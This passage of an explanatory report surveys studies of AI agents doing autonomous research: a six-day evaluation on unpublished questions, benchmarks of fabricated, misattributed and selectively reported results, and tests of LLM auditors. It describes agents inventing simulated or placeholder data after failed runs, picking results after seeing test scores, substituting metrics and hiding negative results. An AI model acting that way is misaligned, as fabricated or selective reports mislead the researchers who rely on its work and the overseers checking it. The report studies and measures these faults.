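People also ended most of the failed experiments, so the revision agent rarely had to act. This saved computing time but left unclear what would have happened next. WM-1's tree search might have returned in a second attempt, or the next version might have been even simpler. The study shows the revision agent changing a project's direction after a failure only once, in AS-1, and that change led to the published paper.

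## Six-day runs on unpublished research questions

AS-1 reached a conference with a topic that people had chosen partly because it was easy. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues published in July 2026 and revised in August, describes a harder test. The Princeton-led team had agents work for six days on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. The original papers' authors graded the results.

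The team calls this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original study without seeing that study. The agent can't find the answer online and can't have learned it in training, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

### Why the team avoided peer review

Sakana's team, like Trehan and Chopra, used the verdict of a conference or workshop as evidence that its system worked. Kirgis and colleagues think such verdicts are too noisy to show this. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Submissions have since grown so fast that many papers go to reviewers who don't know the subject. NeurIPS also doesn't ask reviewers to verify every line.

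Papers are easy to generate, so a developer can also submit many and report only the acceptances. If each weak paper has a 15% chance of getting in, a developer who submits ten has about an 80% chance of at least one acceptance. That acceptance would be little evidence of how often the system does good research.

### Two questions and a budget

For the first question, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and their collaborators asked whether a chatbot's personality can be split into separate traits, each controlled by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The usual alternative, activation steering, changes the signals inside the model while it runs. The agent had to produce a method, evidence on whether the traits were independent, and a test of whether they affected a behaviour the agent had not trained. Kirgis and colleagues call this the Personas project.

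The second question came from Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and his co-authors. It concerned TabPFN and similar models, which read a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training. Their accuracy can drop unnoticed when the new rows differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when the difference harms accuracy, but not otherwise. The alarm also had to use a property specific to these models, so that the same idea would work less well, or not at all, on ordinary ones.

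Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had a Linux machine, access to the open web, $3,000 of model credits and a separate GPU allowance. Each agent could start subagents, keep a research log, and check its remaining time and money at any point. One subagent acted as a referee and saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. The agents also had instructions to use three outside AI reviewing tools, including a paid one called refine.ink.

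In earlier pilot runs, agents settled on an approach too soon. The team therefore barred agents from writing a paper during the first 48 hours unless a critic subagent judged that they had explored enough.

People intervened three times. They repaired a fault in OpenClaw, extended the 120-hour deadline by 24 hours, and asked for a more readable rewrite of each paper.

### What the graders thought

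| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, objected that the agent had hand-picked its five main traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and that its results did not hold when it expanded the set to ten. The main measure of a trait was also close to circular, because the agent trained a model on, say, cheerful text, then counted how many words in the output came from a list of cheerful words.

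Nguyen's main complaint was that the agent's conclusion didn't follow from its evidence. The agent had tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. It recommended an alarm based only on the model's outputs, which Nguyen considered nearly the same as published methods. The alarm scored 0.76 on synthetic data and 0.60 on real data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

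Both graders were still impressed by the agents' literature reviews and by their use of hundreds of GPU hours without serious trouble. They also found the agents' first hypotheses close to their own early ideas. Africa thought one result might be significant. Earlier research had found that training a model on harmful answers in a narrow area can make it behave badly in general, but the agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper's frank account of its limitations, although he thought it sometimes overstated them.

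The agents therefore kept complicated technical work going for six days. Neither got stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, although nine of 11 collaborators had expected before the experiment that at least one would.

### The Personas run

The agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It tested the first, saw some basic positive results and dropped the other two. Exploration ended after five hours, and the critic approved it at the first attempt.

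The agent set out to show that training a trait also changes untrained behaviour. An early test found no such effect, so the agent took the negative result as its finding and quickly expanded the test to Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and to Llama 3.

The referee subagent gave the first draft 3 out of 10. The agent then ran stronger experiments the referee had asked for. It later compared its method with a rival way of steering the model, using the same training budget for both, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. The paper received 4 out of 10, a weak reject, in each of three more reviews.

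At the original deadline, the agent reported that the paper was finished but below its target standard. It used the extra day to run a nine-hour test of a new method on three GPUs. The test failed decisively, and the agent recorded the failure and stopped.

### The TabPFN run

This agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. It then argued that the detector it had been looking for could not exist. The critic twice refused to approve its exploration, which continued into the second day. The agent still committed to its main finding 40 hours earlier than planned.

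The technical work remained careful well into the run. Four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found and fixed the cause. After the first draft, a test on a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding. The agent rechecked the statistics and found an error.

The agent then revised the paper through ten rounds of AI review, and the paper scored 4 out of 10 every time. The agent declared the work finished with three and a half hours left, received the extension, and submitted a final version that its own referee again rated a weak reject.

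The ten scores are a rough record of quality over the run, and they show neither decline nor progress. However, the agents produced no good paper to test the referee on, so it may give 4 out of 10 to almost anything.

### Caveats instead of a new study

The AI reviews contained most of the objections the human graders later raised. The last review of the Personas paper described the traits as hand-picked and asked how a fixed word list could measure verbosity. The last review of the TabPFN paper pointed out that six failed statistics did not prove that nothing would work, which was also Nguyen's main objection.

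The agents ran more experiments when a reviewer made a specific request, but when the criticism concerned the foundations of the study, they narrowed their claims and added qualifications. The TabPFN agent spent days documenting a negative result more thoroughly when it could have looked for a seventh signal or designed a more sensitive test of the first six. Africa observed during the Personas run that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

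Kirgis and colleagues think the agents had trouble ranking the criticisms. The final AI review of the Personas paper listed 20 weaknesses, up from ten in the first, while Africa had seven. A fatal flaw appeared beside many minor complaints, and the agent gave them similar weight. The agents also put too much trust in the most lenient outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which recommended accepting early drafts of both papers.

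The added qualifications probably made the papers harder to read. Africa called the prose "dense and heavily hedged", and the agent's own referee criticized a 40-line passage of argument with imaginary reviewers. If an agent adds another defence after each round of criticism, a paper can become less readable the longer the agent revises it, even if the agent remembers everything. The drafts could show whether this happened, but the team reports no measure of clarity across them.

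### Judgment, creativity and backtracking

Kirgis and colleagues sort the failures into five modes. The first is poor judgment about what a top conference requires. Both agents relied on small, hand-made or synthetic datasets and treated weak evidence as conclusive. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect. If one of the TabPFN agent's six approaches had worked, and its test had a 50% chance of detecting this, the agent would still have rejected all six half the time. The rejections may have been right, since Nguyen had found in his own work that such signals don't help, but the agent was wrong to infer that no other signal could.

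The second failure mode is a lack of creative problem solving. The agents had good ideas at the start, but once those failed, they did not reframe the question or build a stronger test.

The third is a failure to backtrack. The agents reran experiments and corrected errors, but neither abandoned its project and started again. They could have given the question to a subagent that hadn't seen the failed attempts, but they rarely did, though they routinely used subagents for other work. The Personas agent's last experiment is a partial exception because it tried a new method, but the agent had less than a day left by then.

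The team's members disagree about the cause. Some attribute it to a lack of creativity and others to "epistemic lock-in", in which an agent becomes unable to revise a view it has adopted. Lock-in develops during a run, so a fresh agent with the same data should escape it, but if the problem is a lack of creativity, a fresh agent would get stuck too. Restarting the TabPFN project at hour 14, with the data but without the first agent's conclusions, would help distinguish between these explanations.

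### Unspent budgets

The fourth mode is poor awareness of resources. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model credits unspent:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Model credits spent | $1,130 of $3,000 | $1,235 of $3,000 |
| GPU credits spent | $392 of $500 | $69 of $100 |
| Reviews by own referee | 4 | 10 |
| Used the refine.ink credit | Yes | No |
| Forced context resets | 5 | 14 |
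| Expert score | 2/6 | 1/6 |

The agents frequently checked their budgets in the logged runs, so they had not forgotten them. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents have a poor sense of what they can do in a given time. Models learn from text written by people, for whom a few hours is barely enough to revise a paper. An agent could read and edit the same paper hundreds of times in that period. The same problem occurred on PostTrainBench, a test in which agents train small language models, where people had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

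The agents had spent 78% and 69% of their GPU allowances, and the TabPFN agent had only $31 left. It could have afforded much more reading, thinking and rewriting, but perhaps not another large set of experiments. Limited GPU money doesn't explain the early decisions, which the agents made when they had spent almost nothing.

### Instruction drift

The fifth mode most resembles losing track of the instructions: the agents broke explicit rules that they had acknowledged early in the run. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, and NeurIPS would have rejected them for this without review. Both also exceeded the abstract length limit. The agents ignored rules about how long to explore, and one never used its credit for refine.ink, the strongest reviewing tool it had.

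Kirgis and colleagues blame "context rot during compaction". Context rot usually means that a model uses information less well as its input gets longer. Compaction can also remove a rule altogether. On this account, the agent had the page limit in its context window on the first day and had either lost it or stopped acting on it by the fifth. The team concludes that an agent working on a project for several days must actively manage what stays in its context, and that current agents don't do this well.

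Forgetting explains some of the broken rules better than others, and it explains the exploration rule poorly. The Personas agent stopped exploring after five hours, when its instructions were still fairly recent. The team had also allowed the critic to waive the 48-hour minimum, and the critic did. This looks more like an agent moving on too soon with a lenient critic's approval than like forgetting.

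The page limit is a better candidate, because it matters only at the end, days after the agent first reads it. But the agent could also have remembered the limit and still exceeded it by adding an answer to every criticism. The unused refine.ink credit fits the explanation best, because nothing in the daily work would have reminded the agent of a tool it had never opened.

The team's account of instruction drift does not include a check of the exact text in the model's context window, which would show whether each rule was still there when the model broke it.

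Nguyen noted that the main text of the TabPFN paper and an appendix described different procedures for triggering the alarm, which may be another loss of coherence. Africa similarly complained that the terminology shifted throughout the Personas paper. An agent that revises a paper many times could change a method in one place and forget to change it in another. People make the same mistake, and neither grader rejected a paper mainly because of these inconsistencies.

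### Fourteen resets and five

A software fault led to an unplanned test of the agent's memory. Anthropic attaches cryptographic signatures to its models' reasoning, and OpenClaw handled these in a way that crashed the session. The team's fix cleared the context and restarted the session with a short summary of the error and a pointer to the project's files. The agent lost its accumulated context this way 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run.

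Kirgis and colleagues saw no difference between the runs in paper quality or in how the agents failed, and they conclude that the context resets had little effect. If lost context were the main cause of failure, the TabPFN run should have gone noticeably worse.

The comparison is very weak, however. The two runs had different questions and graders. Neither run was free of resets, so the first five might already have caused most of the harm. Both papers scored near the bottom of the scale, which left little room for a difference to appear. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent with five resets has a 60% chance of writing a paper that experts reject, and an agent with 14 has a 95% chance. That would be a large effect, but experts would still reject both papers 57% of the time.

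The small differences between the two runs suggest that resets are harmful. The run with 14 resets received the lower score, and its agent never used refine.ink. With only one run on each side, either difference could easily be a coincidence.

The resets are also an imperfect test of lock-in. Each one cleared the agent's context, which might have freed it from its earlier reasoning, but the agent then went back to its own files. Those files presumably recorded that it had rejected the six approaches, so an early mistake could persist through a reset.

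### A rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol

The team repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own scaffold. At every turn, the agent read a file with nearly all the same instructions, so compaction could not easily remove them. Whenever the agent stopped before its budgets ran out, another copy of the model reviewed the paper and the scaffold sent the agent back to work.

The paper was again poor. Its experiments were too small, it made no new contribution, some figures were badly formatted, and it had no appendices. The agent did find a real dataset with a distribution shift, whereas the Opus agents had relied almost entirely on synthetic shifts. It also recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly.

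The agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying different hypotheses and began to scale up a candidate only when little was left. It had a few hundred dollars for writing, enough for only a couple of revisions.

Kirgis and colleagues say this run reproduced nearly all of their failure modes. That fairly describes the finished paper, but the two agents got there differently. The Opus agent committed to one finding after 14 hours and refined it for days, while the GPT agent explored for too long and had no money left to develop what it found. A remedy for premature commitment might have made the GPT agent's run worse.

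The instruction file is the most useful difference for the coherence question. The agent received its instructions at every turn and still ran weak experiments, so forgetting is unlikely to explain them. The team also doesn't mention the agent ignoring rules about exploration or page limits in this run, which is consistent with forgetting having caused those failures in the first two. But the model, the scaffold and the review loop all changed at once, and a single rerun can't separate their effects. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues warn in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that it is hard to attribute a change in an agent's performance to any one component.

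Shorter work produced similar failures. In pilot runs, Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning took no more than a few days to return papers that had the same faults and were even less clearly written. The team then asked Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, to improve the scaffold using the pilot logs. Fable 5 drew broad conclusions from a single example and swapped rules around without fixing the main problems.

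### Objections and replies

The graders had co-authored the evaluation, knew that an AI system had written the papers, and had their own answers to the same questions, all of which could affect their grades. Africa, for example, remarked in his notes that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he wouldn't include this in a review. Kirgis and colleagues reply that both papers were plainly poor, and they invite other experts to judge the material they have released. Some of the faults, such as the page count and the contradictory descriptions of the alarm, don't depend on a grader's taste, though the exact scores might.

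Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate. Before the experiment, 12 collaborators gave a median 30% chance that the graders would rate an agent's paper a weak accept or better. If that estimate was right for each paper, two rejections would occur about half the time, so the scores alone should hardly change anyone's mind. The logs are more informative because they show how the agents failed. Kapoor and Narayanan say the team spent over a hundred hours analysing them (*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, 2026). They also acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI, and such views can influence what one notices when reading logs. They would like people who disagree with them to join the core team for future tests.

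Cong Lu, who helped create Sakana's AI Scientist, told *Nature* that the agents had too few guardrails and that a more restrictive scaffold would easily fix some of the problems, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of the magazine's report. He is probably right about the broken rules, since a program can reject a ten-page PDF or keep the agent exploring for 48 hours. It is less clear how a program could make the agent explore well, and the AI Scientist's own fixed stages didn't prevent a badly designed experiment.

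The agents also had to deliver a paper and could not give up, so an agent without a positive result had a strong reason to write a negative one. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this may have influenced the TabPFN agent, but they think a human researcher would have changed course while there was still time. The requirement can explain why the agent wrote the paper it did on the last day, but it explains less well why the agent abandoned the search on the first day.

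Finally, the original authors had months to work and far more computing power than the agents. The team replies that it based the budgets on those authors' estimates and gave each agent only one question from a larger paper. It adds that the complaints it received were about which experiments the agents ran, not how many. It expects more time would have produced longer papers with the same central faults.

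Length alone is not enough to make such agents fail. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's previous experiment, in which a similar agent running the older Opus 4.6 built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. That job also had many steps, but the agent could tell whether each one had worked. Agents have also done well on research tasks with an automatic score.

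In August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the evaluations on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Testing Fable 5 may be difficult because Anthropic deliberately limits its abilities in frontier AI research. R&D World points out that this safety measure also restricts what outside evaluators can measure. Kapoor told *Nature* that month that the team was testing better models, improving the scaffold and collecting papers. The team does not appear to have published results from these follow-ups by early October, so the findings still apply only to Opus 4.8 and, on one question, GPT-5.6 Sol.

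## Fabricated and selectively reported results

Before the six-day runs in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, seven of 11 collaborators expected the agents to cherry-pick results or keep testing until something looked significant. The paper reports that the agents instead started with marketable claims and gave them up in favour of negative results. Many other agents have been less careful, often in runs of only a few hours.

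The faults that people tend to call fabrication have different causes. An invented number has no source. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), a paper on AI agents in the Earth sciences, describes an answer that placed an inland city about 392 kilometres from the coast. The figure was roughly right, but the agent's data included no such distance.

Placeholder data stand in for real data that a program lacks. In the same project, after a download failed, agents put random numbers in variables whose names suggested they held model output. Such code runs normally and produces tables and figures, even though nobody has measured or simulated anything.

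A real number can also come from an invalid experiment, as in Sakana's workshop paper, where the test set overlapped with the training set. In selective reporting, the experiments may be sound but the unfavourable results are left out. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) describes an evaluation in which agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this in passing or not at all, and most of the claimed improvement disappeared once the evaluators removed the improper selection.

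Alfaqeeh and colleagues add misattribution, in which an agent attaches a real number to the wrong experiment. One paper gave its method's average error as 0.045, but in the agent's files that number was the standard deviation of a different run. A reader who found no support for the claim could easily assume the number was made up.

### How a failed run becomes a finding

In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) traced one false result back through the logs. Their system, MLR-Agent, uses a language model to write an idea and a proposal, Claude Code to run the experiments, and a language model to write the paper.

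In this case, the experiment failed to run, and Claude Code generated simulated results instead of reporting the failure. The writing stage works from the coding agent's report, figures and command log, and the paper presented the simulated scores as findings. A human reviewer noticed that the R² scores, which measure how much of the variation a model explains, were unrealistic. A language model that reviewed the paper and its code found the simulation.

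According to Chen and colleagues, fabrication often starts with an ordinary problem such as a runtime error or a missing software library. It happened even when the agent was explicitly told not to fabricate results.

*PRBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce physics papers, found the same sequence. An agent wrote plausible simulation code and ran into errors, slow execution or calculations that would not converge. It then filled the output files using simplified formulas, fixed values or curves fitted by hand. These files would have passed a check on format alone. In one quantum-physics task, the agent's implementation looked complete, but the data for several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

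### What MLR-Bench measured

*MLR-Bench* is often cited for its finding that coding agents produce fabricated or invalid results in 80% of cases. That figure comes from experiments on only ten of its 201 tasks, all run with Claude Code and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Eight of the ten relied on synthetic or placeholder data. Chen and colleagues used all 201 tasks, which come from workshops at three leading machine-learning conferences, to test six models on ideas and proposals.

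Eight out of ten gives a 95% interval of about 49% to 94%, so fabrication was common with this agent, but the exact rate is uncertain. The result is not evidence of how often the other five models would have fabricated experiments.

Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, identified the fabrication by examining the code and logs. Ten experts who reviewed papers also scored them low for soundness, averaging 4.42 out of 10, compared with 3.73 from the models. But averaging the two models' scores hides a large disagreement. When Chen and colleagues compared MLR-Agent with the tree-search version of Sakana's AI Scientist, Gemini gave MLR-Agent 2.0 for soundness and AI Scientist 5.0, while Claude gave them 5.6 and 2.4.

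In a further analysis, human reviewers checked the evidence for the problems the models had flagged. They confirmed fabricated results in more than half of each system's ten papers, and in almost all of the AI Scientist's. Methods that a paper described but the code never implemented were about as common. Because the reviewers started from what the models had flagged, they could have missed problems that neither model flagged.

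### Has the rate fallen?

Nobody appears to have repeated these ten experiments with 2026 models, so the comparison is indirect. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents the same brief guidelines and had each write 39 computer-science papers. Reported results did not match the files in 5% of papers by Codex with GPT-5.4, 31% by Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and 77% by Kimi Code with K2.5. Zhang and colleagues call these mismatches fabricated results, though some could be misattributions.

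The latest measurement is from October 2026. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents each write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions chosen by scientists who were mostly from US national laboratories. GPT-6 Astra graded the work, including its own. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues analysed the same papers and give these figures:

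| Agent's model | Papers that passed, out of 15 | Average share of integrity criteria met | Median hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 5.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.6% | 19.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 5.6 |
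| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 13.9 |

The 84% failure rate in *Into the Unknown* is not directly comparable with the 80% in *MLR-Bench* because the two tests measure different things. *Into the Unknown* fails a paper for a single unmet criterion. Some papers claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten random seeds when the agent had used nine. Papers failed criteria about whether they matched the code 52% of the time, and criteria designed to catch hard-coded values about 1% of the time.

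Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced individual numbers by hand. Of 211 reported results in 18 papers, 158 had proper support, 47 came from the wrong source, and six had no source in the files. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are misattributed. The six results with no source were not necessarily fabricated, since an agent may have computed a value without saving it.

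Outright fabrication has therefore probably become rarer in the strongest agents, but inaccurate reporting remains a serious problem. The improvement is uneven. Claude Opus 5 met fewer criteria than the older Opus 4.8, and Kimi K2.5's 77% is about as bad as the worst results measured in 2025.

The grades also depend on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Both judges put OpenAI's agents first, so Astra's lead did not come only from grading its own work.

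Agents may still invent data when a task cannot be completed honestly. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) found integrity problems in 34.2% of 231 runs with seven models. In the scenarios most likely to produce fabrication, no model ever gave the right response, which was to say that the data were insufficient and stop.

### Separating four faults

A finished paper may have several faults at once, which makes their causes hard to identify. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) designed a separate test for each of four faults. They ran the tests on Agent Laboratory, an open-source system that takes a project from literature review to report, and on the tree-search version of the AI Scientist, with o3-mini writing its code.

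Both systems worked on an artificial problem that the models could not have seen in training. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether to accept or reject it. One rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol.

To test how the systems choose benchmarks, Luo and colleagues had them pick four of 20 datasets, which varied in difficulty and had meaningless names. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, although the order was random. The AI Scientist preferred easy datasets, which made up 47.1% of its choices when it was given the best previous score for each dataset and 18.0% when it was not. It made these choices while proposing an idea, before running any experiments.

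The leakage test used deliberately wrong labels. If 20% of the test labels are flipped at random, a program that has learned the true rule perfectly can score only 80%, so a clearly higher score suggests that it had access to the test labels. One of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored slightly above its limit. Five of the AI Scientist's runs also exceeded their limits, and three of those scored 100%.

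Luo and colleagues inspected the runs and found that the systems had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with a dataset they generated themselves, and some of the papers did not disclose this. Neither system had looked at the test labels. The systems did obtain the scores they reported, but on a different and often easier test.

To test for metric misuse, Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable versions of accuracy. One gave more weight to examples with many different shapes, the other to examples with many colours. They then corrupted labels to make one version look worse and checked whether the systems would hide it. Agent Laboratory's choice mostly depended on which version the instructions listed first. When the shape version came first, it reported only that version in all 20 runs, even when the colour version would have looked better. The AI Scientist often reported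 both, but in 30–60% of runs, depending on the condition, it used some other measure instead.

The clearest evidence of bias came from the test of post-hoc selection, which means choosing what to report after seeing its test scores. Luo and colleagues asked each system to choose from sets of five finished experiments, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test scores and asked it to choose again. A system that followed proper practice would ignore the test scores and make the same choice.

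Agent Laboratory chose the experiment with the best training and validation scores 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% after it. For the AI Scientist, that rate fell from 82.0% to 31.5%, while the rate of choosing the experiment with the worst training and validation scores rose from 0% to 49.0%. This selective reporting is partly a fault in the scaffold, because the component that chooses the experiment can see the test scores. Hiding those scores until the choice is final would remove that fault.

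### What auditors need to see

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. They had to insert some faults by hand, including data leakage. Guessing would give 50% accuracy:

| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
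| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did little better than guessing when it had only the paper. Logs and code helped a great deal, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of projects without a given fault. If one project in ten had that fault, only about 22% of the auditor's flags would be correct. The auditor could be useful for deciding which projects a person should inspect, but not for rejecting papers automatically.

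Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the lenient tool that the six-day agents had relied on too much. It reads only the manuscript. It gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to ICLR. When AI reviewers could also inspect the files, the average fell by 0.85 points.

An auditor also has to check where in the agent's files a number appears. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that checking only whether it appears anywhere accepts 87–95% of unsupported numbers, because most of them do appear somewhere. They wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the agent's paper with the labels around it in the files. People judged 78 of the 85 numbers it certified to be properly supported. However, it could certify only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest were also properly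 supported.

### Results that agents obtain and then ignore

An agent gains little from having the right evidence if it does not act on it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying the ions in a solution or mapping a hidden circuit. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, each run in two simple scaffolds.

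The team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments. It then linked related steps, and a result with no link to later reasoning counted as ignored. People also labelled 25 runs and agreed with the model 95.7% of the time.

| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Never updated a belief | 71% |
| Ignored evidence it had gathered | 68% |
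| Stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| Revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| Tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

Agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs, but this figure is not the share of evidence they ignored. They did so more often in procedural tasks (82%) than in those that required hypotheses (60%), although they performed much better on the procedural ones. Some of the ignored results were probably unimportant, such as a confirmation that a file had loaded. The low rate of revision after contrary evidence is more worrying, although some runs may have had nothing to revise.

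Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot solve the problem. In their statistical model of success, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the scaffold for 1.5%. But their two scaffolds differed mainly in how the agent requested its tools, so the comparison provides little evidence about scaffolds that force an agent to repeat a failed test or prevent it from submitting a result without a log.

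Agents were also given part of a successful earlier run to continue from. In procedural tasks, one or two good steps improved the success rate. In the harder tasks, agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution, so a good start did not compensate for weak reasoning later.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined agents on 100 research tasks and found that they often judged their own work correctly but did not act on that judgment. The agents also substituted metrics and concealed negative results.

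### Does a longer run produce more fabrication?

No published experiment appears to have counted fabricated results while varying run length on a fixed task. The closest evidence is Alfaqeeh and colleagues' analysis of the 135 papers in *Into the Unknown*. Longer runs tended to have lower integrity scores, with a correlation of −0.37. The median duration was 2.3 hours for runs that passed and 9.2 hours for runs that failed.

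Comparing runs by the same agent and allowing for differences between tasks removes the association between longer runs and lower integrity scores. GPT-6 Astra works quickly and reports accurately, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 are slow and report less accurately, which creates a correlation even if run length has no effect. After these adjustments, doubling the run time lowers the integrity score by an estimated 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

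This is good evidence against a large effect over several hours, but it is observational. Lee and colleagues set no time limit, so each agent decided when to stop. A careful agent might run longer because it was checking its work, which would hide any harm from length. The scores also cover integrity in general, and few of the runs lasted close to six days.

The three agents that Zhang and colleagues tested also show no simple relationship between run length and mismatched results. Kimi Code had the shortest runs, averaging 4.1 hours, and the most mismatched results. Codex averaged 6.8 hours and had the fewest, while Claude Code averaged 13 hours and fell in between. Zhang and colleagues think Kimi Code's short runs may partly explain its mismatches, because it did not use all the time available for experiments.

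*PRBench* links data fabrication to run length by attributing it partly to instruction drift. That may be right, but an agent that still had the instruction would behave the same way if it prioritised producing a complete set of files. The explicit ban on fabrication in *MLR-Bench* did not stop Claude Code, although a reminder when the experiment failed might have worked better. Repeating the instruction at that point in some runs but not others would test the drift explanation directly.

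Selective reporting can get worse with length even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a system tries several equally good methods, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests them on 1,000 examples. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

If the system reports only the best test score, it will overstate the accuracy by about 1.5 points on average after five attempts, 2.6 after 30 and 3.2 after 100. These figures assume the methods' scores vary independently. Methods tested on the same examples would have partly correlated scores, so the real overstatement would be smaller, but it would still grow with the number of attempts.

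Without checks at handovers, longer projects could also be more likely to contain fabricated results, even if agents invent them at a constant rate. If 2% of experiments fail and leave a made-up result, a project with ten experiments has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and a project with 100 has an 87% chance. A check that catches four out of five made-up results would reduce these chances to 4% and 33%.

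Checks between stages seem to help. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites a test in which an agent claimed success on all eight tasks but none was verified, and this gap closed only when the scaffold required verification. In the six-day runs, the supervising agent was instructed to double-check its subagents' work, and it caught all five times they misreported results. The developers in *From FAIR to AWARE* went further and banned synthetic fallbacks, so a tool that cannot reach its data must return an explicit failure.

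But handovers between agents can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues had a single agent do everything from the idea to the paper, and the share of papers with mismatched results still ranged from 5% to 77%. The choice of model and coding tool mattered far more than any effect of run length these studies have detected.

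## Groups of agents working for days to months, with and without an automatic score

The agents that spent six days on unpublished questions could not compute how good their research was. Some problems have an automatic score, meaning a program can measure success after every attempt, and groups of agents have beaten human researchers on several of these problems within days. A community of 936 agents ran for twelve weeks, mostly without a common score. The agents generally reported their measurements accurately but produced few new ideas.

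### Nine agents on weak-to-strong supervision

In weak-to-strong supervision, a small model (the teacher) labels the training data for a larger model (the student), and the researcher looks for a way to make the student better than its teacher. It is a small-scale version of a future problem, in which people may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A program can score any solution by its "performance gap recovered":

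PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is a test score, and the ceiling is the score the same student gets when trained on correct labels. For example, the PGR is 0.75 if the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and a new method gets the student to 75%.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent worked in its own computing environment, posted findings to a shared forum and could download the others' code. The agents sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR. Within five days, the group reached a PGR of 0.97 on a dataset of preferences between chat answers. This took a total of 800 hours of work across the nine agents and cost about $18,000.

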